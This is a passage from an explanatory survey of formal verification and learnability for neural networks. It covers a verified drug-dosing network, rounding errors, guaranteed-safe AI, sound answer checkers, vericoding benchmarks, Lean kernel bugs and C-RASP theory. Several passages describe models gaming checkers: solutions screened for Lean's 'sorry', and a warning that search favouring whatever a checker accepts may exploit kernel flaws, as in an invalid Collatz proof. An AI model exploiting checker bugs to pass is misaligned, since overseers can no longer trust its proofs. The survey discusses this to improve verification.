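For example, if the limit is 20 and the concentration is now 12, the next dose may add at most 8 at its peak. Network verifiers generally need conditions that are linear in the network's inputs and outputs, and this one is linear because κ contains the exponentials.

The rest of the argument is an induction over doses. Doses must be far enough apart that each one passes its peak before the next is given. When the network chooses a new dose, the drug level from earlier doses is therefore falling from its current value c. The new dose adds at most C_safe − c, so the total stays within the limit until the next decision, when the same reasoning applies. Tools that instead simulate the network and the patient together, step by step, accumulate approximation errors and can cover only a limited period.

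The researchers used Vehicle, a language for specifying properties of networks, to write the property once, in ordinary clinical units. Vehicle translated it into queries for Marabou, a network verifier, which checked the network. Vehicle also passed the property to Rocq, a proof assistant, in which the researchers proved the induction. Sirman and colleagues note a closely related method for aircraft collision avoidance, in which a proof about the aircraft's motion yields the condition that the network must meet.

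The researchers acknowledge that Rocq accepts Marabou's result as an assumption, without a certificate it could check, so a bug in Marabou or Vehicle could invalidate the whole proof. They also acknowledge that Marabou cannot handle the strict inequalities that arise when searching for violations of a "≤" condition. They therefore proved a slightly different property, that when the concentration is within 1% of the limit, the network recommends less than a tiny amount, which they count as zero.

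The researchers did not evaluate how well the network treats patients, since they only wanted to show that a network could satisfy the property. The property only sets an upper limit on the dose, so a network that always recommended almost no drug would also satisfy it, even though the infection would go effectively untreated.

Other gaps lie in the model. The proof covers adults of 50 to 100 kg with temperatures between 36.5 and 40 °C, and it requires the right values of kₐ, kₑ and V for each patient. Sirman and colleagues acknowledge that more accurate models divide the body into several compartments. Theirs also assumes that patients swallow the drug, whereas hospitals give vancomycin by drip for infections in the blood because the gut hardly absorbs it. And the formal total counts only the doses that the network gives, so any drug present at the start drops out of the calculation after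 the first decision. (This last gap looks easy to close, because that amount can only fall.)

### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Most such proofs treat the network as a function of real numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision and round after every operation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias et al., 2025) shows how even a trivial property can fail as a result. In exact arithmetic, the function x/(|x| + 1), which some networks use in place of ReLU, never decreases as x grows. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, its value falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286.

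One rounding error is harmless, but a network performs millions of operations. The order of additions affects the rounding, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on different hardware. Manino and colleagues cite work showing that these differences are large enough to invalidate many of the proofs that network verifiers produce. One remedy is to verify the code that runs. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code, none with more than 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the correct verdict on 11% and a wrong one on 3%, and reached no verdict on the rest.

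Rounding also complicates the competition. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that missed the required conditions by a small margin, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could be correct under the rules. Since 2026, the input of a counterexample has to lie exactly within the permitted region. If its output violates the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers don't count the result as evidence against another tool's proof.

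Part of the trouble was the query language. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, the common standard, had no precise grammar, so different tools accepted different variants. It allowed only one network with one input and one output. It had no way to state whether numbers were real or rounded, and it did not define the mathematical problem that a query represents. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) fixes all four faults, and the team formalised the new standard in a proof assistant. Users can now declare that a network computes in 32-bit numbers, or compare two networks in a single query.

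The new standard makes a mismatch between proof and program visible, but the tools still have to reason about rounding, which is harder. ONNX, the file format used for the networks, also has no formal definition of what its operations compute. Programs usually rescale inputs before running the network, and Alberti and colleagues point out that the file the verifier examines often omits this step. The proof may then concern different inputs from the ones its readers have in mind.

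### From networks to the world

Some researchers want to extend proofs from networks to their effects on the world. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro have called provably safe systems the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a framework for "guaranteed safe" AI with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification in the model, or at least that the risk of a violation stays below some bound. Vancomycert has small versions of all three: a model of the body, a limit on the concentration, and Marabou and Rocq as the verifier.

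The main objection is that a proof applies to a model of the world, and the world may differ from that model. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in its software. They had no proof that the rover would land safely, because that also depended on its hardware and on conditions on Mars. Self-driving cars also have no proof that they won't crash, even though such a proof would be worth a lot of money.

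For the dangers that worry people most, an adequate model seems very far away. Using a new virus's genome to predict whether it would harm people could require simulating a human body over a period of years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. The model would also need data on the body's initial state, and mapping about a millionth of one human brain produced 1.4 petabytes. It is also unclear what a model would have to include to prove that a chatbot never misinforms anyone, since a true statement can mislead when someone repeats it out of context.

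It is also hard to show someone else that a proof applies to a particular physical machine. Anyone can recheck a mathematical proof, but a buyer cannot easily confirm that every circuit in a machine matches the design in its proof. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot tell which network produced the answer.

Defenders reply that much of this criticism is aimed at claims they don't need to make. For example, it would be useful to prove that a DNA synthesiser cannot produce certain known pathogens, and this would not require simulating the human body. Similarly narrow goals include computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, and AI chips that stop working outside a permitted area or after a set time. These are reasonable targets, though the synthesiser proof would not cover pathogens that nobody has listed, and all of them assume that the hardware behaves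 as designed.

A world model also doesn't have to be exact if all its errors are on the safe side. A model that overestimates every drug concentration would still support a proof that the real concentration stays below the limit. This works when people understand the system well enough to know which errors are safe, as they might with a drug or a braking car, but they don't understand a human reader's reaction to an argument that well.

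Better AI mainly helps with the verifier, which is becoming the easiest of the three parts to supply now that machines can write proofs millions of lines long. A proof can't establish whether a single container is a good enough model of a patient, so pharmacologists have to test that using blood samples.

In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues argued that existing methods could not provide provable guarantees for learned components in open environments. They proposed statistical guarantees instead. These would bound average error, meaning the probability of failure weighted by how often each input occurs in use. Such a bound holds only as long as the mix of inputs stays the same.

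Their proposal builds on FOCETA, an EU-funded project that combined simulations of whole systems with tests and proofs about their learned parts. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public funder, has backed Safeguarded AI, a programme that follows Dalrymple's approach more directly. Sirman and colleagues, whose goals are more immediate, want Vehicle to give Rocq a full certificate instead of an assumption. They also hope to extend their induction to other systems whose response to each action rises to a single peak and then dies away.

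## Checking each answer instead of the system

Nobody has a proof like Vancomycert's for a large language model. But if a user runs each of the model's answers through a sound check, the answers that pass are certain to be correct.

Suppose the task is to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. Finding them takes some searching, but a single multiplication confirms that 83 and 97 are correct. Whether an accepted answer is correct depends only on the specification and the checker. The learner determines the yield, which is how often it produces an acceptable answer.

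### How many attempts it takes

If each independent attempt passes the check with probability p, then k attempts produce at least one accepted answer with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

At p = 5%, at least one of 60 attempts succeeds about 95% of the time. In general, a 95% chance of at least one success takes roughly 3/p attempts, so a model that is right once in a thousand tries needs about 3,000. If p is zero, more attempts don't help.

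A sound check works with a much less accurate model than voting does, because the right answer only has to appear once. If a model is right 40% of the time and otherwise repeats one wrong answer, adding votes makes the majority answer less likely to be right. With a sound check, ten attempts are enough to get the right answer 99.4% of the time.

The formula applies to one problem at a time, so an average pass rate can mislead. Suppose a model passes 5% of its attempts over a set of 100 problems. If its chance is 5% on every problem, it will solve about 95 of them when given 60 attempts at each. If it always solves five and never solves the rest, it will solve only those five with the same 60 attempts.

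### From a specification to a proved program

The answer being checked can itself be a program, which is especially useful because one accepted program can then handle any number of inputs. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) use "vericoding" for tasks in which a model is given a formal specification and must return a program with a machine-checkable proof.

One of their tasks is to add two binary numbers, written as lists of bits with the lowest place first. The value of an empty list is 0, and the value of any other list is its first item plus twice the value of the rest. So [0, 1, 1] has the value 0 + 2 + 4 = 6. For any two lists v and w made up of 0s and 1s, the specification requires a result r such that

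- r contains only 0s and 1s, and
- val(r) = val(v) + val(w).

A suitable program adds the way people do on paper, starting with a carry c of 0:

1. If both lists are empty, return the list [c].
2. Otherwise, take the first bit of each list, using 0 for a list that has run out, and add both bits to c. Call the total s.
3. Output the remainder of s after division by 2. Continue with the rest of both lists and the new carry ⌊s/2⌋.

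For 3 + 1, the lists are [1, 1] and [1]. The first two totals are both 2, so the program outputs 0 twice and carries 1 each time. The result is [0, 0, 1], or 4.

The proof shows slightly more than the specification asks, namely that the result's value is val(v) + val(w) + c for any carry of 0 or 1. If both lists are empty, the result is [c], whose value is c. Otherwise, let a and b be the first bits and v′ and w′ the rest of the lists. Assuming that the claim holds for v′ and w′, the result's value is

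(s mod 2) + 2(val(v′) + val(w′) + ⌊s/2⌋) = s + 2val(v′) + 2val(w′).

Since s = a + b + c, this equals val(v) + val(w) + c. The total s is at most 3, so the new carry is again 0 or 1, and every output is a bit. By induction the claim holds for lists of any length, and setting c to 0 gives the specification.

As with sorting, a useless program can satisfy either clause alone. Always returning the empty list satisfies the first, and the proof takes one line. Returning a list that contains only the ordinary sum satisfies the second, since for 3 + 1 the program returns [4], which has the value 4. A checker would accept a proof that each program satisfies its clause. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of their translated specifications, they found a handful with trivial solutions like these. In some, a language model had dropped a condition during translation, and others were already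 incomplete when people wrote them.

### How often models succeed

The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications, of which 10,868 passed the researchers' quality checks. A screen first checks a model's solution for known ways of cheating, such as Lean's keyword "sorry", which stands in for a missing proof. The verifier then checks the program and proof. If the solution fails either step, the model gets the error messages and tries again, up to five times on most tasks.

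Models available in 2025 solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Adding a description in English made no significant difference. The comparison between languages is rough because the sets of tasks differ. The languages also differ in how much of the proof a person or model must write. An automatic solver handles most of the logic in Dafny and Verus, so *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark of classical algorithms, describes their main obstacle as syntax and Lean's as the search for a proof. The solutions that passed have proofs in all three languages, so Lean's lower figure means that more tasks went unsolved.

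The figures are also dated. Bursuc and colleagues report that on an easier task, proving existing Dafny programs correct, the success rate rose from 68% to 96% within a year. By 2026, according to Anthropic's *formalizing fermats last theorem*, Claude could write a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Many early attempts failed, but they only wasted time. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model invents nonsense when writing a proof, because the checker will reject it and make the model try again.

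### Proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), a collaboration with the verification company Theorem, describes the largest application to everyday software so far. It covers 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by running software on huge numbers of generated inputs. Each OSS-Fuzz test is a small program that passes arbitrary data to part of a library.

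Claude turned the fuzz tests into specifications and wrote the proofs, which Rocq checked, according to the Ukrainian news report *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* (РБК-Украина). The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). They are about the compiled machine code, so a compiler bug cannot invalidate them.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that, for 239 entry points and every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all. The work exposed one bug in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. Another bug let a counter fall below zero, which could cause a decompression program to write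 outside its permitted memory. Claude fixed the bugs it found and proved the corrected versions, so the guarantee does not cover uncorrected versions still in use.

The property is a partial specification, so an image decoder that returned a black square for every picture could satisfy it. The proofs also assume a single-threaded program with all its library code built in, running on a RISC-V processor under a mathematical model of Linux. Most phones and laptops use other processors. The proofs also don't cover an application that calls the same library differently from the fuzz test.

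This limited property is probably why the work could cover so many libraries. "Does not crash" means the same for an image decoder as for a database, and the fuzz tests already existed. To prove that outputs are correct, someone would have to specify what each library is for.

A later Anthropic experiment suggests how much such a specification helps. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a search for 21 known logic bugs, which make software break one of its own rules, or invariants, often without crashing. Given only the source code, Claude Mythos 5 found eight of them by writing informal correctness proofs. When the researchers also supplied the invariants, it found all 21. Ordinary code review found 11 without the invariants and 20 with them. These gains probably overstate the value of a full specification, because an invariant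 chosen for a known bug is also a hint about where to look. The model may also have remembered some of the older bugs from its training data.

### What the checker depends on

A checker is also a program and can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted the proof, but it was invalid and exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. The release notes for Lean (2026) explain that the bug allowed a proof of "false", from which any theorem follows. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a forum post that quotes Lean's developers, says they pushed a fix an hour after receiving the report.

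One defence is to run the same proof through several independently written kernels, which are unlikely to share a bug, according to Hindustan Times. The independent checker nanoda did not have the Lean bug. But Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both the Lean bug and an unrelated bug in nanoda. Lean's notes describe another invalid proof that both programs accepted.

Such bugs are a small risk when a model's mistakes are accidental, because a random mistake is very unlikely to exploit a flaw in the kernel. The risk is greater when training or repeated attempts favour whatever the checker accepts. A strong search may then find a flaw for the same reason that the robot arm found a way to flip its block.

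A correct checker also leaves out whatever lies beneath the proved program. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* examines lean-zip, a compression library with proofs in Lean. One of its main theorems states that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, for any file under 1 GB. Over a weekend, a Claude agent ran the library more than 105 million times on generated inputs. Two bugs turned up, both outside the proofs. One let an attacker overload the program, which no specification had ruled out, and the other was a memory error in the runtime, the C++ code on which all compiled Lean programs depend. (The theorem is also weaker than it sounds, since it would hold for a pair of functions that leave every file unchanged.)

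People still have to compare the formal statement with what they meant. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, the company Succinct reports that most of the human work on a research paper's proofs went into the statements and definitions, which needed dozens of rounds of review. Even a valid proof may not support the accompanying text. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen found that OpenAI's Lean proof for the Navier–Stokes problem does not match its paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, but mathematicians who study the paper may be reading a different argument from the one Lean checked.

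### Having the model call a program

For many exact tasks, the simplest approach is to have the model call an ordinary program, either an existing one or one it writes for the task. A model that passes two numbers to a multiplication routine doesn't need to have learned how to multiply, which the four-digit network failed to learn.

The program may correctly carry out a calculation that does not match the user's question. If someone asks how many days a course from 3 to 10 March lasts, and the model translates this as 10 minus 3, the program correctly returns 7, but the course lasts eight days, counting both the first and last. The mistake is in the translation, so running the program again will not reveal it.

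The model can also choose an unsuitable tool. The product of 123,456,789 and 987,654,321 is 121,932,631,112,635,269, but a typical spreadsheet keeps only about 15 significant digits and replaces the last three with zeros. A routine for whole numbers of any size gives the exact product. The model can also make an error when copying the program's answer, as in the swapping puzzles of Guo and colleagues.

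When a model calls a program, that step becomes exact, but the call doesn't check the whole answer. A new program may also have bugs that make its output wrong, unless the model proves the program correct or a sound check covers the output.

### When checking doesn't work

Checking an answer cannot show that it is correct if nobody has a complete specification. For example, a developer can confirm that a recommended video exists and is suitable for children, but not that it was the right one to recommend.

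Sometimes checking an answer takes as much work as the task itself. The obvious sound way to check a product is to multiply again, which makes the model's answer unnecessary. Casting out nines, which compares remainders after division by 9, takes less work but is not sound, because it accepts 480 as the product of 12 and 34 as well as the correct answer, 408. The work can also depend on which answer the model gives. Checking a proposed solution to a 3-SAT puzzle takes moments, but if the answer is that the puzzle has no solution, nobody knows a form of proof that is always short.

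A system that has to act immediately may not have time to replace a rejected answer. Suppose a car's controller must decide every 50 milliseconds, and generating and checking an answer takes 25, so it can make two attempts. If each attempt independently has a 90% chance of passing, both will fail in 1% of decisions, or once every five seconds on average. The car then needs a fallback, such as a simple braking rule, which must also be safe in that situation.

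### Learned checkers

Developers who have no sound way to check a learned system's answers often use a second learned system to judge them. The judge's mistakes matter more when right answers are rare. Suppose a model is right once in 1,000 attempts, and the judge accepts every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones. About 9% of the accepted answers will be right. More attempts make it more likely that the judge accepts an answer, but they don't change the share of accepted answers that are right.

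A judge can make systematic errors even when the rule for checking is simple. In *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to decide whether a sequence of actions is possible and reaches its goal. An ordinary program can do this by following the plan one action at a time and tracking the situation. The transformers had to answer without writing out any steps. The researchers trained them on plans of up to 100 actions and tested them on plans of 101 to 200.

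The transformers' accuracy on longer plans depended on how actions affect the situation. In one task, actions add coloured balls to bags or remove them. If a plan may add red only when it is absent and remove it only when it is present, the transformer can determine whether red is in the bag by counting additions and removals, which attention does well. Accuracy stayed high on longer plans in this version. In another version, adding a colour that is already there has no effect, so after two additions and one removal the bag contains no red, even though additions outnumber removals. The transformer has to find the last action that affected red, and accuracy fell as plans grew longer.

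The worst results came from Lights Out, a game in which pressing a light switches it and its neighbours on or off. A light's final state depends on whether an odd or even number of presses affect it, so the checker has to compute parity. On the longer plans, the transformer did no better than chance.

The researchers then gave each press a different name for every possible state of the lights it affects, so pressing a corner light has eight names. With these names, the transformer generalised perfectly. But a plan in this form already records the state of the affected lights before each press, much as written steps record the running parity. The checker only has to confirm that these records are consistent, and whoever writes the plan has to keep track of the lights.

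These were small networks trained for one task. A large model that follows the plan in writing would probably do much better, but it would still not be a sound check. Category Labs reports in *finding bugs that frontier models miss* that formal verification of parts of its Monad blockchain exposed bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed.

Using a learned judge before a sound check is safer than using it instead of one. The judge can filter out unpromising answers or set the order in which answers are checked, which helps when the sound check is slow. If it discards a right answer, the system may return fewer right answers, but every answer must still pass the sound check before it is returned.

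## Predicting suitability from theory

A developer with a formal specification can train a network to see whether it learns the task, but a failed run may only mean that the settings were wrong. Theorists have therefore looked for properties of a task and a learner that predict the outcome before training. Classical measures describe how varied a set of rules is. A newer approach is to check whether a particular architecture can express the required rule in a short program, and for transformers this has predicted results much better than the classical measures.

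### VC dimension and statistical-query dimension

The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the largest number of inputs that a class of rules can label in every possible way. For example, the rules "answer 1 if x is at least t", one for each threshold t, have VC dimension 1. They can give a single number either label, but none of them can answer 1 for the smaller of two numbers and 0 for the larger. Linear classifiers with d input features have VC dimension d + 1.

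If the class of rules a learner can choose from contains the right one, the learner needs roughly as many examples as the VC dimension of the class divided by the average error allowed, whatever the input distribution. The encouraging bound that György and colleagues quote for linear classifiers is of this kind.

VC dimension is usually too coarse a measure for neural networks. A ReLU network's VC dimension is typically at least as large as its number of weights, so the bound gives no guarantee until there are more examples than weights, and real networks often do well with far fewer examples. VC dimension also doesn't account for how the learner searches. Parities over a secret subset of d bits have a VC dimension of only d, which suggests they are easy to learn, but gradient descent fails on them when d is large.

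The statistical-query dimension accounts for the difficulty of searching for the right rule. It applies to learners that can't see individual examples and can only request averages over the input distribution, which they receive with a small error. Gradient descent is roughly this kind of learner, because each gradient is an average over a batch. The dimension is the size of the largest set of rules in the class that are almost uncorrelated with one another. When it is large, each average contains very little information about which rule is right. For the secret parities it is 2ᵈ, which fits the nearly uninformative gradients that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues found.

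Both measures describe a class of rules, however, and a developer often has one fixed rule in mind. A class with a single member has a VC dimension of 0 and a statistical-query dimension of 1, whether that member is majority or the parity of the whole string. Yet transformers learn majority easily and struggle with parity. Neither measure depends on the architecture or predicts what happens on inputs longer than those in training.

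### A task whose learnability the axioms leave open

In 2019 the computer scientist Shai Ben-David and colleagues published a counterexample to the idea that a precise description of a task is enough to determine whether a machine can learn it. Researchers had long believed this idea, according to the University of Waterloo's *Measuring AI's ability to learn is difficult*.

In this task, numbers arrive at random from an unknown distribution, and the learner must choose a finite set of numbers that captures nearly all of the probability. This is easy for whole numbers, because the learner can pick every number up to the largest it has seen. After n draws, the chance that the next number is larger than all the previous ones is at most 1/(n + 1), so 99 draws are enough to reduce the expected missed probability to at most 1%.

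The method works because only finitely many whole numbers come before any given one. No ordering of the real numbers has this property. Whether a cleverer method exists for the real numbers depends on how many sizes of infinity lie between them and the whole numbers. The standard axioms of mathematics (ZFC) do not settle that, so they can neither prove nor disprove that the task is learnable. *A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms* (2017), the preprint of this result, adds that nothing like the VC dimension can characterise learnability in this general setting.

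People often call such a task "undecidable". Taylor (2019), in *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms*, prefers "independent", because "undecidable" can also mean that no computer program can compute the answer. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (2026) presents another case, in a class with a VC dimension of only two. In this case, the learner sees only positive examples, may not use randomness, and must return a rule from the class.

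These results have almost no bearing on ordinary tasks because they concern infinite sets of inputs and allow any mathematical function as a learner, including functions that no computer could evaluate. A computer that stores numbers in 64 bits can represent only finitely many, and the set of all those numbers captures all of the probability. The theorems rule out a test that settles every conceivable learning problem, but a test for one architecture and one kind of task is still possible.

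### The RASP-L conjecture

The most successful test of this kind predicts length generalisation in transformers. It began with RASP, a programming language from 2021 in which each line describes something a transformer layer can do. RASP has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) defined RASP-L, a version of the RASP programming language without operations that a transformer can represent but has trouble learning, such as finding the halfway point of an input of any length. They conjecture that a transformer will probably stay correct on inputs longer than those it was trained on if one setting of its weights could solve the task at every length, a short RASP-L program can solve it, and the training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them.

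They found short programs for counting upwards, finding the most frequent symbol, sorting, and copying a list of distinct symbols. Transformers generalised to longer inputs on all four tasks. They found no short programs for parity, addition, or copying a list with repeated symbols, and transformers failed on these tasks. On parity and addition, accuracy was no better than chance on inputs only five symbols longer than those in training.

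The researchers also used the conjecture to raise accuracy on one task and lower it on another. Addition has a shorter program if the answer starts with the lowest digit and labels mark which digits belong together. With this format, most networks trained on somewhat more than 40 digits could add 50-digit numbers, even when a carry ran through the whole sum. For the task of finding the most frequent symbol, the researchers wrote out intermediate steps that look natural to a person but have no short program, and accuracy fell. These results are better evidence for the conjecture than the original seven tasks, because other researchers had already studied most of those.

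But RASP-L has no complete formal definition, so nobody could prove that a task has no RASP-L program. A failed search might only mean that the programmer missed one.

### A program for majority

In *Counting Like Transformers*, Yang and Chiang (2024) defined a smaller language, C-RASP, that makes such proofs possible. Each line of a program computes either a true-or-false value or a whole number at every position of the input. A line can test which symbol is at the current position, combine earlier true-or-false values with "and" and "not", or count how many positions so far satisfy a condition. It can also add, subtract and compare counts. The program's answer is the last line's value at the last position.

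This program decides whether a string has more a's than b's:

1. A(i) = the number of positions up to i that hold an a
2. B(i) = the number of positions up to i that hold a b
3. M(i) = whether A(i) > B(i)

For the string abaab it computes the following values.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | a | b | a | a | b |
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
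| M | true | false | true | true | **true** |

A transformer's attention computes averages, so it obtains A(i)/i and B(i)/i instead of the counts A(i) and B(i). Comparing these averages gives the same result as comparing the counts, for strings of any length.

Lines can also count the positions where a comparison holds. To check whether brackets match, a program counts the opening and closing brackets up to each position, then counts the positions where there are more closing brackets than opening ones. The brackets match if that last count is zero and the totals of opening and closing brackets are equal. Yang and Chiang proved that every C-RASP program can be translated into a transformer that works on inputs of any length, and that a transformer with fixed-precision numbers can be translated back into C-RASP.

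### Why parity has no program

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved that no C-RASP program computes parity. They started with strings made up only of a's, where each program gives the same answer for all sufficiently long strings.

- A line that only tests the current symbol has the same value everywhere.
- A line that counts such a condition either stays at 0 or goes up by 1 at every position. Any sum or difference of these counts therefore changes at a constant rate.
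- A quantity that changes at a constant rate can cross another number only once. After some position, every comparison therefore keeps the same value.
- Counts of those comparisons then also change at a constant rate, so the argument repeats for each further level of counting.

The parity of a string of a's switches with every new symbol and never settles, so no program can compute it.

Huang and colleagues also considered a larger language whose programs can test some properties of a position, such as whether it is even, and look a fixed distance back. Such a program can tell whether a string of a's has an even length, but it still can't compute parity when b's separate the a's by wide, equal gaps. If the gaps are chosen for the particular program, every a is at the same point in each repeating pattern and has only b's within reach. The position tests then give no useful information, so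 the first argument applies again.

A different proof shows that copying is outside the class. Suppose one person sees the first half of an input and another sees the second half. For any rule in the class, the first person can send the second everything needed in a message whose length grows only logarithmically with the input's length. Copying an arbitrary string requires sending all of it. Addition and multiplication are at least as hard, since adding zero or multiplying by one copies a number. The "greater than or equal" rule of György and colleagues is also outside the class when one number follows the other, because the second person needs every digit of the first number.

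### The guarantee and its idealised learner

Huang and colleagues prove that if a task has a program in the larger language, an idealised learner eventually generalises to longer inputs. For each length n, the learner considers the transformers that are right on every input of length up to n/2 and picks one that nearly minimises a penalty. The penalty rises with the number of layers and heads, the precision and size of the weights, and the strength of attention between distant positions. Once n exceeds some threshold N₀, every transformer the learner picks is right on all inputs of length up to n.

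The proof works by elimination. Because the penalty stays bounded, the learner chooses among only finitely many underlying algorithms. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some finite input length, so once the training inputs are long enough to include all of these mistakes, only correct algorithms remain.

Real training, by contrast, uses only a sample of the inputs, and gradient descent may not find the transformer with the smallest penalty. Huang and colleagues also give no estimate of N₀. They covered transformers that learn a separate code for each position or have no position codes, whereas many current language models encode relative positions. The theorem also doesn't prove that training must fail on tasks without a program, and the evidence for that is mainly experimental.

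### How well the prediction held up

Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of length up to 50 and tested them on lengths from 101 to 150. Five of their eight algorithmic tasks have programs: two versions of majority, a task that interleaves three majority problems, sorting, and copying distinct symbols. As predicted, the transformers generalised on these five and failed on the other three: parity, addition, and copying with repeats. The prediction also held on 17 regular languages (sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise), of which 13 have programs and four provably don't.

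Some of these results would be hard to guess. One of the four is the set of strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which the last symbol other than 2 is a 0. A conventional program can recognise these strings by remembering one symbol. C-RASP can't pick out the last occurrence of a symbol, and transformers failed on this task. The plan-checking transformers of Sarrof and colleagues also failed when they had to find the last relevant action. Yet transformers succeeded with brackets nested up to twelve deep. Standard circuit complexity predicts these results much less well. For example, it ranks addition as easier than majority, but transformers generalised on majority and not on addition.

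The procedure favoured success. For each task, the researchers chose the network size and learning rate that worked best on lengths 51 to 100. For most tasks, they then averaged only over runs that were perfect at the training lengths. If a program exists for a task, we can therefore expect some reasonable setup to generalise, but not necessarily every training run.

### When a program exists but is too long

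Parity on strings with at most k a's has a program for any fixed k, which checks whether the number of a's is 0, 2, 4, and so on up to k. By the original theory, transformers should therefore generalise on this task, but in experiments they fail even at k = 50. This is a serious problem for the theory because every real test has a maximum length, and any rule on bounded inputs has a program, even if it just lists the strings to accept.

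Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, propose that program length explains the failures. For parity with up to k a's, the program needs a number of comparisons proportional to k, which is 26 when k is 50. The counting task, checking that a string has more than k a's, needs only one comparison, and writing 50 in binary takes six digits. The researchers proved that a number of training strings exponential in the program's length is enough. That number is polynomial in k for the counting task but exponential in k for bounded parity.

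The proof uses compression. To tell two programs apart, a learner needs a string on which they disagree. Such a string may be extremely long, but there is always one with a short description, such as "a repeated 1,000 times, then b". There are far fewer short descriptions than long strings, so the researchers could replace an earlier, doubly exponential bound with an exponential one.

The result is an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that bounded parity needs exponentially many examples. The failures are consistent with the theory but don't follow from it. Zetzsche and colleagues did prove that bounded parity has no program as short as the one for counting, and in their experiments transformers generalised almost perfectly on counting but not on parity. The bound covers two restricted versions of C-RASP. For the full language, earlier work showed that no algorithm can compute how long the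 training strings must be.

### Deciding membership automatically

Making a prediction for a new task requires finding a program or proving that none exists, and either can be difficult. Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) automated this for regular languages in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*. Their procedure takes a table of all the ways strings can change the recognising machine's state and determines whether that behaviour can be built from counters. It runs in time polynomial in the size of the table, which can be much larger than the machine.

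Two of the example languages look almost alike. One contains strings made of the blocks ab and bbaa, and the other contains strings made of ab and aabb. Transformers generalise on the first but not on the second. The difference is clearer if each a is a step up and each b a step down. In the first language, short blocks go above the starting level and long ones go below it, so a program can count them separately. In the second, both go above it. A program can then miss an irregular block such as aababb, because earlier short blocks have already misaligned its counts.

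Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 125 regular languages. They trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols to report the machine's state after each symbol, and tested them on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect far beyond the training lengths for languages with a program, but fell sharply soon after 50 symbols for the others.

Their main results show the best of up to five successful runs for each language, out of as many as 1,000 attempts with different starting weights. The failures are more convincing because even the best run failed. But a developer needs to know how often an ordinary run works, so the successes are less useful for that purpose.

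### What pretraining changes

Each of these networks learned one task from scratch. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the predictions hold for pretrained language models, using Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models had to copy strings or find the symbol next to a given one.

The theory predicts no difference between finding the symbol to the right and finding the symbol to the left. But the pretrained models were consistently better at finding the one to the right, probably because predicting text gives them much more practice at it. They were also poor at a task that has a program, finding the neighbour of a symbol's first occurrence, and nearly perfect at a task that doesn't, copying repeated symbols. So pretraining changed which tasks were easy, at least on strings of up to 50 symbols.

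The predicted weakness reappeared on longer texts. The researchers asked models to copy paragraphs of about 500 tokens of scrambled pseudo-Latin, so the models couldn't use meaning to predict the next token. Most copying errors began after a token that had several different successors in the paragraph, so looking up its earlier occurrence did not determine what came next. Further training on the retrieval tasks removed the difference between left and right where the theory guarantees generalisation, but the tasks without a program stayed hard. These models date from 2024, and the results don't show at what length a current model would begin to make such errors.

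### What intermediate steps change

In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the theoretical power of written steps remains if the transformer must also learn them in a way that generalises to longer problems. They proved that if the steps use a fixed set of symbols and each has a C-RASP program, the whole procedure can solve only problems that fixed-depth circuits with threshold gates can solve. The same limit applies without any steps.

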